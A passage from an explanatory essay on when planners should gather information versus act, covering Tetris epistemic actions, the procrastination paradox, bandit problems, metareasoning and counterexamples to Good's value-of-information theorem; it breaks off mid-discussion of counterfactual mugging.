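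The recordings give less support to the idea that people plan at five separate levels. People moved from one object to the next in the same way whether or not they had just finished a larger part of the task, such as filling the kettle, and Land and colleagues found no pauses between these larger parts. They do mention two patients with frontal head injuries who could no longer organise the larger parts of simple routines, which suggests that the brain may treat those parts as units. But the tea study itself shows only that small actions come with their own looks.

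### Turning a piece to find out what it is

An eye movement does little except gather information. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) asked whether people also gather information with actions that normally have another purpose. They studied Tetris, a video game in which shapes of seven kinds fall one at a time. The player turns each shape and slides it sideways to fill complete rows. The shapes fall one square every 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a wasted keystroke can leave too little time to place a shape well.

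Kirsh and Maglio call an action *pragmatic* if its main function is to bring the player physically closer to the goal, and *epistemic* if its main function is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. Sliding a piece towards its final column is normally pragmatic. Turning a piece to see whether it fits, instead of imagining it turned, is epistemic.

If players turned shapes only to place them, a shape with four orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns with equal probability, an average of 1.5. Players turned every kind of shape measured more often than this predicts. A few turns came within a tenth of a second, before the player could have decided where the shape should go. Kirsh and Maglio rejected the explanation that players were starting early on a rough plan and correcting it later, because a shape turned too far needs one to three more turns to fix, and even experts regularly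 made extra turns.

Some of these early turns reveal which shape is entering. A shape enters from the top of the screen and can take about half a second to appear in full at medium speed. Turning it can bring its hidden squares into view 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players made such turns mainly when they didn't already know the shape. They turned it more often when neither the visible part nor its column identified it. When the column did identify it, they turned it no more often than a shape they could identify by sight. They were unaware of this pattern, and none of the players whom Kirsh and Maglio interviewed had noticed that shapes start in different columns.

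Players also checked a piece's position by sliding it to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. They did this before about 1% of drops. The slide takes the piece away from its target, so it can't be a useful move in itself. Players checked when the piece was far above its landing place, where they are more likely to misjudge the column. Experts normally dropped pieces from about 16 squares up, but from about 20 after a check.

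A third use of turning was to save mental effort. Players could turn a piece by 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated from a pilot test with three players that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. The standard formula can't give the value of such a turn, because a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. Calculating the value requires knowing how the player thinks and how long each mental operation takes.

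Kirsh and Maglio believed that experts limit their mental effort partly by doing more of this. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, disagreed after examining 173 games by 59 players. Most of the data came from two tournaments, where the players' best qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305 points. They counted pieces that a player slid in both directions, turned in both directions, or turned further than any placement could require. On the looser measures, these movements were more common in the second-weakest group than in the weakest, but much rarer among experts. Players with over 100,000 points each slid at most 2% of their pieces to the wall and back. In a game of 1,281 pieces and more than a million points, one player turned a piece too far once and turned pieces back and forth five times.

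These counts include turns by players who changed their minds about where to put a piece, as Destefano and colleagues acknowledge. They also miss any turn that helped a player think but was in the direction needed anyway. The drop among experts is still large enough to be convincing. Destefano and colleagues infer that the players in the earlier research were far from expert, since even 20 hours' practice would probably have put them in the second-lowest of the newer study's five groups.

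Their study doesn't test the early turns that reveal hidden squares, because their version of the game shows each piece in full from the start. They argue that such turns shouldn't count as epistemic in any case, since they make planning possible and no amount of thinking could replace them. But these turns are clear information steps for that very reason, because the player learns a fact she couldn't have worked out. Experts seem to stop making turns that only save mental effort, probably because practice has made the mental work faster, but they still have a reason to turn a piece when they can see only half of it.

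### Where the repetition stops

Some sub-plans require no new information. Once the cyclist has read the number on the card, she can dial it without learning anything more. The same is true of many parts of a job that someone has done before in the same place with the same tools.

People still take many information steps in a practised routine. Land and colleagues found that people making tea watched what they were doing at almost every stage, although psychologists had often supposed that people carry out such routines from memory, with little need for feedback. The exceptions mostly involved touch. One person lifted the lid off the teapot while looking elsewhere in the room. He also adjusted the tap several times in ten seconds while watching only the water. He could feel the lid and the tap, so the movement itself gave him information and he didn't need a separate step to get it.

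Other movements are over before feedback can alter them. When people making tea shifted their gaze, their eyes typically turned about 20 degrees in 70 milliseconds, too quickly for them to see where their eyes were heading and correct the movement. Their eyes also often moved on before their hands reached an object, so they must have completed the reach without watching the object. Information has to arrive before such a movement to guide it, and anything learned afterwards can only guide later ones. Posting a letter is similar on a longer timescale, since nothing the writer learns afterwards can change what the letter says.

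A single observation can serve several later sub-plans, so those sub-plans don't need observations of their own. Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, recorded where people looked while putting up a tent, which took 5 to 20 minutes. Of the looks at objects that people would need later, only 47% were at objects relevant to the current part of the task, while 75% were at objects that people used within the next five steps. People handled the object within 10 seconds of looking in 35% of cases, and within 100 seconds in 75%.

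Looking ahead saves searching later only if the person remembers what he saw. In the tea study, one man had noticed a box of sweeteners 68 seconds before he needed it. He then brought his gaze close to the box with one large eye movement and found it with two smaller ones. About as much time passed between when he first saw the milk and when he needed it again, but he went to the wrong fridge and took 14 eye movements to find it.

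People therefore have to choose between remembering and looking again. In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz discusses an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks. They kept glancing back at the model, though they could easily have memorised several blocks at a time. Pelz concludes that people balance the two methods according to the effort each takes, and that glancing took less effort here than holding the pattern in memory. For the same reason, a cook may check a recipe on the counter a dozen times, but she will write a list before going to the shop, where she can't easily look back at the recipe.

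## When to stop finding out and act

Looking at a recipe takes little effort, but the cook eventually has to start cooking. If most good plans include steps towards better plans, and those better plans do too, a planner might keep improving its plan for ever and never carry it out. Kumar and Kokotajlo discuss this objection in *P₂B* as the *procrastination paradox*, which comes from a puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013.

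### The button that nobody presses

The puzzle has an endless series of days, with a new agent in charge each day. An agent gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses a certain button, and 0 otherwise. All the agents follow the same rule, which is to press the button unless they can prove that a later agent will. They also trust each other's proofs. Today's agent can then reason as follows:

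1. Tomorrow's agent will press the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.
2. If it can prove this, a later agent really will press the button, because its proofs are reliable.
3. Either way, someone will press the button after today, so today's agent can leave it alone.

Every later agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. The reasoning fails because each agent relies on a later one, and no agent ever has to press the button itself. If there were a last day, the agent in charge that day would have nobody to rely on and would press it. A small penalty for delay, such as a 1% fall in utility each day, would also be enough, because the first agent would then do best to press the button at once.

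The puzzle arose in work on AI systems that build their own successors, where a designer would like each system in an endless line to trust the next one's reasoning. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes an endless series of logical theories found earlier by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. The theories never contradict themselves, but some of what they prove is false. Fallenstein presents a series that proves no falsehoods, but each theory in it proves only that the next never contradicts itself, which is a weaker kind of trust.

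A simpler version of the problem is closer to the objection about planning. Suppose an agent can press the button only once, and the reward grows by one unit for every day it waits. If there is no last day, waiting one more day is always better, so there is no best day to press.

Kumar and Kokotajlo reply that although better planning is the *convergent* instrumental goal, it isn't the only thing a planner should do. When an obvious action leads directly to the goal, the planner should take it. They think realistic planners can watch for such actions while working on their plans.

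This answers the objection that the maxim forbids acting, but not the question of when to act. In many tasks, you can act directly towards the goal at any time. Someone with a field to dig can always start digging, but it may be better to sharpen the spade first. One commenter suggested that a planner's reasoning should include recognizing when further planning is worth less than getting something done. That seems right, and it requires the planner to compare the value of planning further with the value of acting now.

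### How much effort to spend on planning better

Kokotajlo replied to this commenter with a much stronger claim. He wrote that the best approach to almost any goal is to "mostly focus on achieving the goal of P2B" and to think about the goal itself only a little, once in a while.

Suppose a clerk has 100 working days to copy old records into a database. She can copy 10 a day, which would give 1,000 in total. She can also begin by spending some days on improving her method, during which she copies nothing. The best number of days depends on how the improvements add up:

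| What each day of improvement adds to her daily output | Best number of days to spend on it | Records copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 record the first time, then 10% less each time | 15 | about 1,525 |
| 1 record every time | 45 | 3,025 |
| 5% of her current output | 80 | about 9,900 |

In the second case, *t* days of improvement lead to (100 − *t*) × (10 + *t*) records. The two factors add up to 110, so their product is largest when both are 55, which means spending 45 days on improvement. With steady gains like these, she should spend less than half her time on improvement. In the third case, the gains compound. If she has *n* days left and spends one more on improvement, she works *n* − 1 days at 1.05 times her present speed instead of *n* days at her present speed. This produces more records whenever *n* is more than 21. If she had 1,000 days, she would spend about 980 of them improving.

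Kokotajlo's claim therefore holds for long projects in which improvements compound, but not for the other two cases. If the clerk had only ten days, she should start copying at once in all three cases.

He could defend the claim by saying that he was writing about cognitive effort, and that a clerk who can copy without thinking is free to think about her method all day. He could also adopt the broad reading of the maxim, which covers ordinary steps towards a goal. But copying records would then follow the maxim too, and the clerk could no longer use the claim to decide how to divide her time.

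### Why learning belongs early

The remaining time matters in the same way when an agent can learn about an option by trying it. Suppose a man is working in a strange town and has lunch out every day. One café is worth 5 units of utility per lunch. He thinks another café, which he hasn't tried, is worth 9 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and he will know which after a single lunch there.

If he has *n* lunches left, the two plans compare as follows:

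- Always go to the known café: 5n
- Try the other café first, then go to the better one: 0.9 + (n − 1) × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5) = 0.9 + 5.4(n − 1)

The trial lowers the expected value of the first lunch from 5 to 0.9, a loss of 4.1, and raises the expected value of every later lunch from 5 to 5.4. He needs at least 11 later lunches to make up the loss, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least 12 lunches remain. With 12 left, the total expected value is 60.3 with the trial and 60 without it. With 11 left, the totals are 54.9 and 55.

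The probabilities and what he would learn are the same in both cases, and only the number of times he could use the answer has changed. With 100 lunches left, the trial is worth an expected 35.5, even though nine times out of ten he gets a worthless lunch and goes back to the first café.

If he is going to try the other café at all, he should do so on the first day, because he loses 0.4 for each day he waits. The same reasoning applies to anything an agent can learn equally well at any time and can use repeatedly. It doesn't apply to information that goes out of date or that will soon arrive without effort. For example, if a colleague plans to eat at the other café tomorrow, he should wait and ask her.

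### Settling for the worse option

The choice between the cafés is a simple *bandit problem*, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it doesn't fully know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and researchers call the options *arms*. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who had medical treatment in mind. Each new patient can have either the standard treatment or a new one, and the result helps doctors choose for the next patient. According to a story that Jacko quotes from the mathematician Peter Whittle, the problem took up much of Allied analysts' energy during the Second World War.

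When there is no fixed last round, researchers often assume *discounting*, where each round counts for a fixed fraction β of the one before. If β is 0.9, an endless series of equally good lunches is worth ten lunches today. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) explains that the best policy under discounting is to give each option an index and choose the option with the highest. The index is the expected immediate reward plus an adjustment for what the agent could learn by trying the option. For the untried café, the index is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9β). With β at 0.9, this is about 4.7, made up of 0.9 for the lunch and 3.8 for what the man would learn. That is less than 5, so he never tries the café. With β at 0.95, the index is 6.2 and he tries it at once.

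The man who never tries the other café has a 0.1 probability of permanently missing a much better one. He has still made the best choice given what he knew and how much he cared about later lunches.

Trying both options doesn't remove this risk when the results vary by chance. Suppose a woman knows that one café serves her a good lunch half the time. A new café is equally likely to do so 70% of the time or 30% of the time. If β is 0.95, her best policy is to start at the new café and leave when the bad lunches outnumber the good ones by three. Even if the new café is the better one, she has a (3/7)³, or about 8%, chance of leaving it. She then goes back to the old café, where she learns nothing more about the new one, so she never has a reason to return. With β at 0.99, she should wait until the bad lunches lead by four, and the probability falls to about 3%. More patience reduces it further,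 but never to zero.

Economists call this *incomplete learning*. According to *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms*, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1992 that whenever an optimal strategy with this sort of discounting selects an option, there is a positive probability that it will select that option forever. But an agent that cares only about its average payoff over an endless future can run any finite number of trials without changing that average. Jacko describes a school of research that ranks finding the better option above avoiding losses during the search.

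The agent can also stop learning while it is still collecting results. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who offers each customer a price and sees only whether the customer buys. In one example, the seller knows that the probability of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, but not which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so the seller can't learn which is right from whether customers buy at that price.

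Suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If the seller gives the second rule a probability of 2/3, that price is exactly 1. The seller learns nothing from the sale, and so charges 1 to every later customer too. The best price is about 0.78 under the first rule and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 6% or 8% of the possible revenue from every customer, depending on which rule is true.

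Harrison and colleagues found two small changes to this policy that keep the seller learning and limit the total expected loss to a fixed amount, however many customers come. But a seller who plans ahead perfectly can also get stuck. They report that Michael Rothschild proved this in 1974 for a finite set of prices, and that Andrew McLennan extended it in 1984 to a continuous range. They stress that McLennan's result depends on discounting.

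When an agent should give up also depends on the kind of evidence it expects. In a survey of research on experimentation, Horner and Skrzypacz compare two cases. A prospector is waiting for good news, and each day without gold makes it less likely that there is any, so he should eventually stop if he finds none. The owner of a new kind of engine is waiting for bad news. Each day without a breakdown makes it more likely that the engine is sound, so she should keep using it until it fails. Both should continue while the probability that the option is good stays above some threshold, but only the prospector stops because nothing has happened.

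### Thinking as a way of finding out

An agent can also learn by working out what follows from what it already knows, and this takes time too. L. J. Savage saw that expected utility theory leaves this out. If someone has to bet on a remote digit of π, under the theory she must calculate the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Lipman (1991), *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, opens with a passage in which Savage asks whether the theory could allow for the time and effort of thinking without leading to paradox.

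I. J. Good, who proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, thought that a rational decision should also take into account the time and effort spent thinking. He distinguished *type I rationality*, which maximises expected utility while ignoring that time and effort, from *type II rationality*, which includes them.

We can put a value on thinking only if we treat the answer as uncertain, even though the agent's knowledge already settles it. Lipman does this by letting the agent consider possible some states of the world that are logically impossible. Thinking then rules some of them out, as an observation would. In his example, the agent can take $100 or choose a gamble that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. About one in 1,150 numbers of that size is prime, so if someone picked the number at random, the gamble is worth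 about $199.80, and checking whether the number is prime would add only about 9 cents. If the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, perhaps because a clever opponent chose it, the check is worth $50.

In *Principles of metareasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1991) developed a way for programs to choose computations by their value. The *value of a computation* is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after computing, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost to the delay. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a related book chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) says an agent shouldn't compute when the delay would lose more utility than the computation is likely to gain, or when the result can't change what the agent does.

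For example, a chess player thinks that one move gives her a 60% chance of winning and another gives her 50%. If a minute's thought about the second move would change her estimate to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability, it would raise her expected chance of winning from 60% to 65%. If it could only change the estimate to 55% or 45%, she would play the first move anyway, so thinking would not help. Using a minute may lower her chance of winning by one percentage point when she has an hour left on her clock, but by eight points when she has two minutes left. With two minutes left, she should move at once even though thinking would improve her choice, because the five-point gain is smaller than the eight-point loss.

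A player who values each minute separately may stop too soon, as can happen when listening for the tiger. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes how similar calculations have been used in medicine to control how much effort a program puts into a problem before it acts or turns to another one.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so it takes time too. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out that a program has to divide its resources between reasoning about how to solve a problem and carrying out the solution. But deciding how to divide them also takes resources, which leads to a regress.

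*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Her first options are amounts of money. But she can also choose among methods for deciding on the amount, such as copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. She can then choose among ways of picking a method, and so on. If she may not be able to find the best amount, it seems arbitrary to assume that she can find the best method for deciding on it.

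Lipman's solution is a set of options that already includes every way of finding out more about the options in it, so adding another level would change nothing. He proves that such a set always exists, although reaching it may require going beyond every finite level. The agent doesn't have to work through these levels, which are only the theorist's method for describing her situation. She takes the option that looks best to her, which may be to do a calculation or to act at once. The proof shows that a theory of limited reasoners can be consistent, but it doesn't settle whether the saver should open the spreadsheet.

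Philippe Mongin took another approach, which Thorstad also describes. He tried to prove that, beyond a certain level, the rational choice at every higher level leads to the same final action, which would make going higher unnecessary. Thorstad doubts that either approach describes the problem real people face, because each further level is much harder to work through than the one before, while the benefit soon shrinks. He also objects to calling an action rational just because it came from a rational way of deciding, since a sensible shortcut can lead to an action the agent has good reason to reject.

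His example of such a shortcut is *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A traveller wants a hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. She might reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up with a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Satisficing may still be a good way to choose, because it saves her a lot of searching.

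Satisficing also gives her a rule for when to stop looking, and she can follow it without first calculating how long to look. Most agents avoid the regress by using rules like this. They often have no other option, because even small problems can be too hard to solve exactly. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, Francetich and Kreps (2023) consider an agent that repeatedly chooses a set of items, such as the members of a team, without knowing how valuable each set will be. They write that, except in very special cases, nobody can solve this problem exactly once there are four or more items to choose from. Someone who has seen how a rule of thumb performed before can still judge how well it works in such cases without knowing the exact solution.

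## Cases in which it is better not to know

An agent sometimes does better not to gather information, even when gathering it takes no time, money or effort. Good's theorem, by which free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, rests on premises about the agent and its surroundings, and each premise fails in some cases. The more common these cases are, and the harder they are to plan around, the more they weaken the claim that most good plans include a step for gathering information.

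### When other people react

One premise, that observing has no side effects, often fails when other people learn the same thing or know what the agent has learned.

Suppose an uncle has left 100 units of money to one of two cousins and nothing to the other. Before the will is opened, each cousin thinks she has an even chance of inheriting. For both, the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so the first 50 units matter more than the next 50. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50 for certain, which has a utility of 7.07. If the lawyer announces the result before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share. Each cousin then has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. A certain 25 units would be just as good, so each would give up as much as half her share to delay the announcement until they have agreed to share.

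Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded that a community would not be justified in paying an outsider anything to tell everyone at once which future state will occur. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this conclusion and objects that it defies common sense and experience. The objection is right about a lot of news, since a village that hears of a coming flood can move its cattle. But the cousins can do nothing with the news except refuse to share. If they sign an agreement to share before the announcement, it does no harm.

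A cousin who read the will in secret would gain by it. She could agree to share when she was due to get nothing and refuse when she was due to get everything, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 7.07 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.54. The other cousin's expected utility would fall to 3.54. If both read it in secret, the winner would always refuse, and each would be back to 5. One cousin's expected utility is therefore:

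| | The other cousin doesn't look | The other cousin looks |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't look | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| She looks | 8.54 | 5 |

Each cousin does better to look, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The example doesn't count against the claim about a single agent's plans, because each cousin has a good reason to include an information step, even though the two also have a good reason to stop each other.

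Ignorance can also help someone to bargain. Suppose a woman is selling an old boat that is equally likely to be sound or rotten. A sound boat is worth 6 to her and 8 to the buyer, and a rotten one is worth 0 to her and 2 to him. She names a price, and he accepts or refuses. What she can expect depends on what each of them knows:

- *Neither knows the boat's condition.* It is worth 5 to him on average, so she can charge 5.
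- *He knows that she has had it inspected, but can't see the result.* She would never sell a sound boat for less than 6, and he won't pay 6 for a boat that may be rotten. She keeps a sound boat and sells a rotten one for 2, which averages 4.
- *She has had it inspected in secret.* She keeps a sound boat, worth 6, and sells a rotten one for 5, which averages 5.5.
- *She can show him the inspector's report.* She sells a sound boat for 8 and a rotten one for 2, which averages 5.

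The inspection hurts the seller only if the buyer knows about it and can't see the result. Her ignorance is useful because he then has no reason to suspect her of hiding anything. A good plan can often avoid this problem by changing who finds out and when. Many steps taken to gather information don't raise the problem because nobody reacts to them, as when a traveller reads a departures board.

### When looking is itself a sign

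In *Newcomb's problem*, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* describes a highly reliable predictor that has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this theory values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. *Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they cause. The choice can't change whether the opaque box is full, so this theory uses the same probability of a full box for both options. *Can you control the past?* calculates that if this probability is 1%, taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.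 Taking both is worth $1,000 more at any probability.

Skyrms adds the offer of a free peek into the opaque box, with a warning that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Someone who follows evidential theory should refuse, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that would be a sign that the opaque box is empty. With a 99% reliable predictor, peeking would lower her expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to look. A follower of causal theory has no objection to the peek, since she will take both boxes anyway. Adams and Rosenkrantz, whom Skyrms cites, had already written about the value of information in evidential theory in 1980.

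Skyrms argued that the theorem holds for causal theory if the result of the observation doesn't change how much the agent values any outcome and tells the agent only about the state of the world. Schwarz doubts this argument and offers a case against it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A woman must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it's raining, which has nothing to do with the boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it predicted that she would look, or $2 in the white box if it predicted that she wouldn't. She thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she does look, she will become confident that the predictor expected this, and will take the black box. But looking can't put money into a box, so before she looks, the black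 box is worth only 50 cents to her. Causal theory therefore implies that she shouldn't look.

Maher published a similar case in 1990. In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) replies with an amended causal theory. It forbids any action that would seem worse than some alternative once the agent supposes that she has chosen it. If the woman supposes that she looks, she should think the money is in the black box. Looking then leads her to the money and not looking would lead her to an empty box, so the amended theory permits her to look. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that it always permits free observations of this kind, under assumptions that include the agent learning nothing from *not* looking.

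The amended theory has problems in other cases. Suppose someone would welcome the death of all psychopaths and has a button that would kill them. She is fairly sure that she isn't a psychopath, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. If she supposes that she presses it, she wishes she hadn't, and if she supposes that she doesn't, she would rather press it, so the amended theory forbids both options.

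None of these arguments weakens the claim about plans much. They apply only when somebody predicts whether the agent will look at the information and rewards or punishes the agent accordingly, and people rarely meet anyone who does that.

### When a glance misleads

Good's proof also assumes that the possible results of an observation exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a case in which they overlap. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, which we can number 0 to 59. A glance shows the direction only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, someone who glances at it can rule out every direction except 52, 53 and 54, and thinks those three equally likely.

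She can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the number is odd and one that pays a dollar if it's even. Without looking, she should buy neither, since each is worth 50 cents. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining numbers are even, so the bet on even seems to be worth 67 cents. She buys it and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the bet on odd and loses too. She can work this out in advance, so she knows that looking will cost her 60 cents.

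One objection is that she could avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. Only a hand at 53 would leave exactly 52, 53 and 54, so if she knew these were the numbers left, she would know the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that a glance needn't tell her exactly which numbers it has ruled out. They accept that this is open to dispute, but think it is enough to show that Good's theorem isn't obvious. Another objection is that a glance would make the middle number the most likely. If she gave it a probability of 0.8, for instance, she would bet correctly. But if the bets were priced differently, the problem would remain as long as each neighbouring number had a probability above 0.25.

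In an example from Pettigrew, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre, and someone is offered a bet that gains 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. The bet is worth −1/3 on average, so without further information he should decline it. He can ask the owner about the colour, and the owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. If he takes the answer at face value, either one raises his probability of teal to 1/2 and makes the bet seem worth 1/2. He therefore accepts the bet whatever he hears, so asking lowers his expected result from 0 to −1/3.

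If he knows how the owner chooses her words, he can infer ochre from "teal or ochre". He then gambles only after the other answer, and asking is worth 1/3. The remedy is to consider under what conditions a source would have made a statement, as well as what the statement means.

The glance at the clock is harmful only because odd and even numbers alternate, so the neighbours of the true number always support the wrong bet. If the bets were on whether the hand was in the left or right half of the dial, the same glance would help. Some overlap between possible results is also harmless. Pettigrew reports a proof by John Geanakoplos that the theorem still holds if the agent learns only truths, also learns what it has learned, and, whenever two possible results overlap, one includes the other.

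### Avoiding risk and uncertainty

People often don't maximise expected utility, and some philosophers think they don't have to. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version of his problem, a person holds one of 100 lottery tickets. She can take £1 million whatever her number, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, £5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and £1 million on the other 89. Many people take the certain million but prefer the riskier option in a related choice where neither option is safe. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility.

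According to the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory, both choices can be rational. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the chance. If £1 million has a utility of 1 and £5 million a utility of 2, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.09, but this agent values it at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than the certain million.

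Suppose someone offers to tell her, for free, whether her ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, both options pay £1 million. If it is, the gamble has a 10/11 chance of paying £5 million, so it is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and she will take it. Either way, she gets what the gamble pays. As she values the options now, the gamble is worth 0.9901 and the sure £1 million is worth 1, so she would rather not be told. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that looking for more evidence isn't instrumentally rational when the possible gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead.

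Agents without exact probabilities may also refuse free information. Pettigrew discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent can bet that the next ball will be yellow or black, or that it will be yellow or red. One rule for such cases is to choose the option with the highest guaranteed chance of winning. The chance of yellow or black is exactly 2/3, but the chance of yellow or red could be as low as 1/3, so an agent who follows this rule bets on yellow or black.

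Suppose she can first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance that it's black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, while the chance that it's red is at least 1/3, so she will switch to the other bet. Looking would therefore reduce her guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such beliefs. They note that the result depends partly on how one thinks an agent should approach a series of decisions.

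One reply is that anyone who refuses free information can be exploited, since a bookmaker could charge her to withhold it. Ahmed and Salow mention the answer, which Bostrom also gives, that she may never meet such a bookmaker. Another answer they mention is that if she knows she would take the gamble after hearing the news, she never really had the option of hearing it and still choosing the certain million.

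Both agents would still accept *complete* information. If the lottery player learned her exact number, she would take the certain million if she held ticket 1 and the gamble if she held any of tickets 2 to 11. Whatever her number, she would do at least as well as if she had chosen either option without knowing it. The same is true of any agent that prefers better outcomes, provided the theorem's other premises hold. This kind of caution is therefore a reason to avoid some partial evidence, but not an observation that reveals everything relevant.

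### Distrusting one's later self

An agent may expect to handle new information badly. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who believes that the song of the sirens will convince him that the rocks are safe, but doesn't consider that future belief evidence that they are. So he arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to steer the ship if he does.

Information can also be harmful because of what the later self wants. Suppose a man will be offered a drink this evening that would give him 7 units of pleasure. Depending on his health, it would do either 12 or 20 units of harm tomorrow, with equal probability. This morning he gives pleasure and harm their full weight, so he wants to refuse the drink in either case. But he knows that by evening he will give tomorrow's harm only half its weight.

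If he learns nothing more about his health, the expected harm of 16 will count as 8 in the evening, and he will refuse. Suppose a free test would show which case he is in. If the harm is 20, it will count as 10 and he will still refuse. If it is 12, it will count as 6 and he will drink, which is 5 units worse than refusing by this morning's standards. The test therefore has an expected value of −2.5. If he gives the bottle away first, the test can't harm him. It also can't help him decide about the drink, but it could help with other decisions, such as whether to see a doctor. Weaknesses like this are common enough to matter, but taking a precaution before gathering the information can deal with many of them.

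### Preferring not to know

People sometimes value not knowing something for its own sake. In another of Schwarz's cases, adapted from Bradley and Steele, someone prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense. A plot summary would tell her who the villain is, and she would then rather read the biography. If she values the unspoilt novel at 10, the spoilt novel at 3 and the biography at 6, reading the summary lowers the value of her evening from 10 to 6.

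A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that reading the novel and enjoying the discovery is a different act from reading it when one already knows the answer. On this description, reading the summary takes away one of the reader's options. Good's proof applies only when the options stay the same, so her case is not a counterexample to the theorem. But this gives her no reason to read the summary, since she wants to find out who did it only at the end of the book.

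More serious cases involve fear. Suppose a woman has an even chance of having inherited an untreatable disease. While she doesn't know, her life is worth 7 to her. It would be worth 10 if she knew she didn't have the disease and 2 if she knew she did, an average of 6. If the result would make no difference to anything she does, she should decline the test. But if it would help her decide how much to save or whether to have children, and those decisions would gain more than 1 unit on average, she should take it. The calculation can therefore include a dislike of knowing like any other disadvantage. This dislike can be strong in people, but an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist has none.

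### Learning something and acting on it

In several of these cases, the harm comes from what the agent will do with the information. Ahmed and Salow defend a principle that allows for this, *Conditionality*. Under this principle, an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent chooses in advance among all the ways its action could depend on the answer, including doing the same thing whatever the answer is. As with the visitor who could ignore the sign, the extra options can't make its best one worse. The argument requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently, as the cautious lottery player can.

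The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. Someone could program a computer to bet one way if a coin is copper and another if it's steel, and never find out which it was. The lottery player can similarly leave instructions to take the certain million whatever her ticket number is. She then has no reason to refuse the news, because it can no longer affect her choice. The man with the drink does much the same when he gives the bottle away. The principle doesn't help the reader of the crime novel, since knowing the villain spoils the book whatever she does next.

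A puzzle called *counterfactual mugging* separates learning from acting more sharply. A predictor who is almost never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this in advance. Ignoring the small chance of a wrong prediction, its two policies compare as follows:

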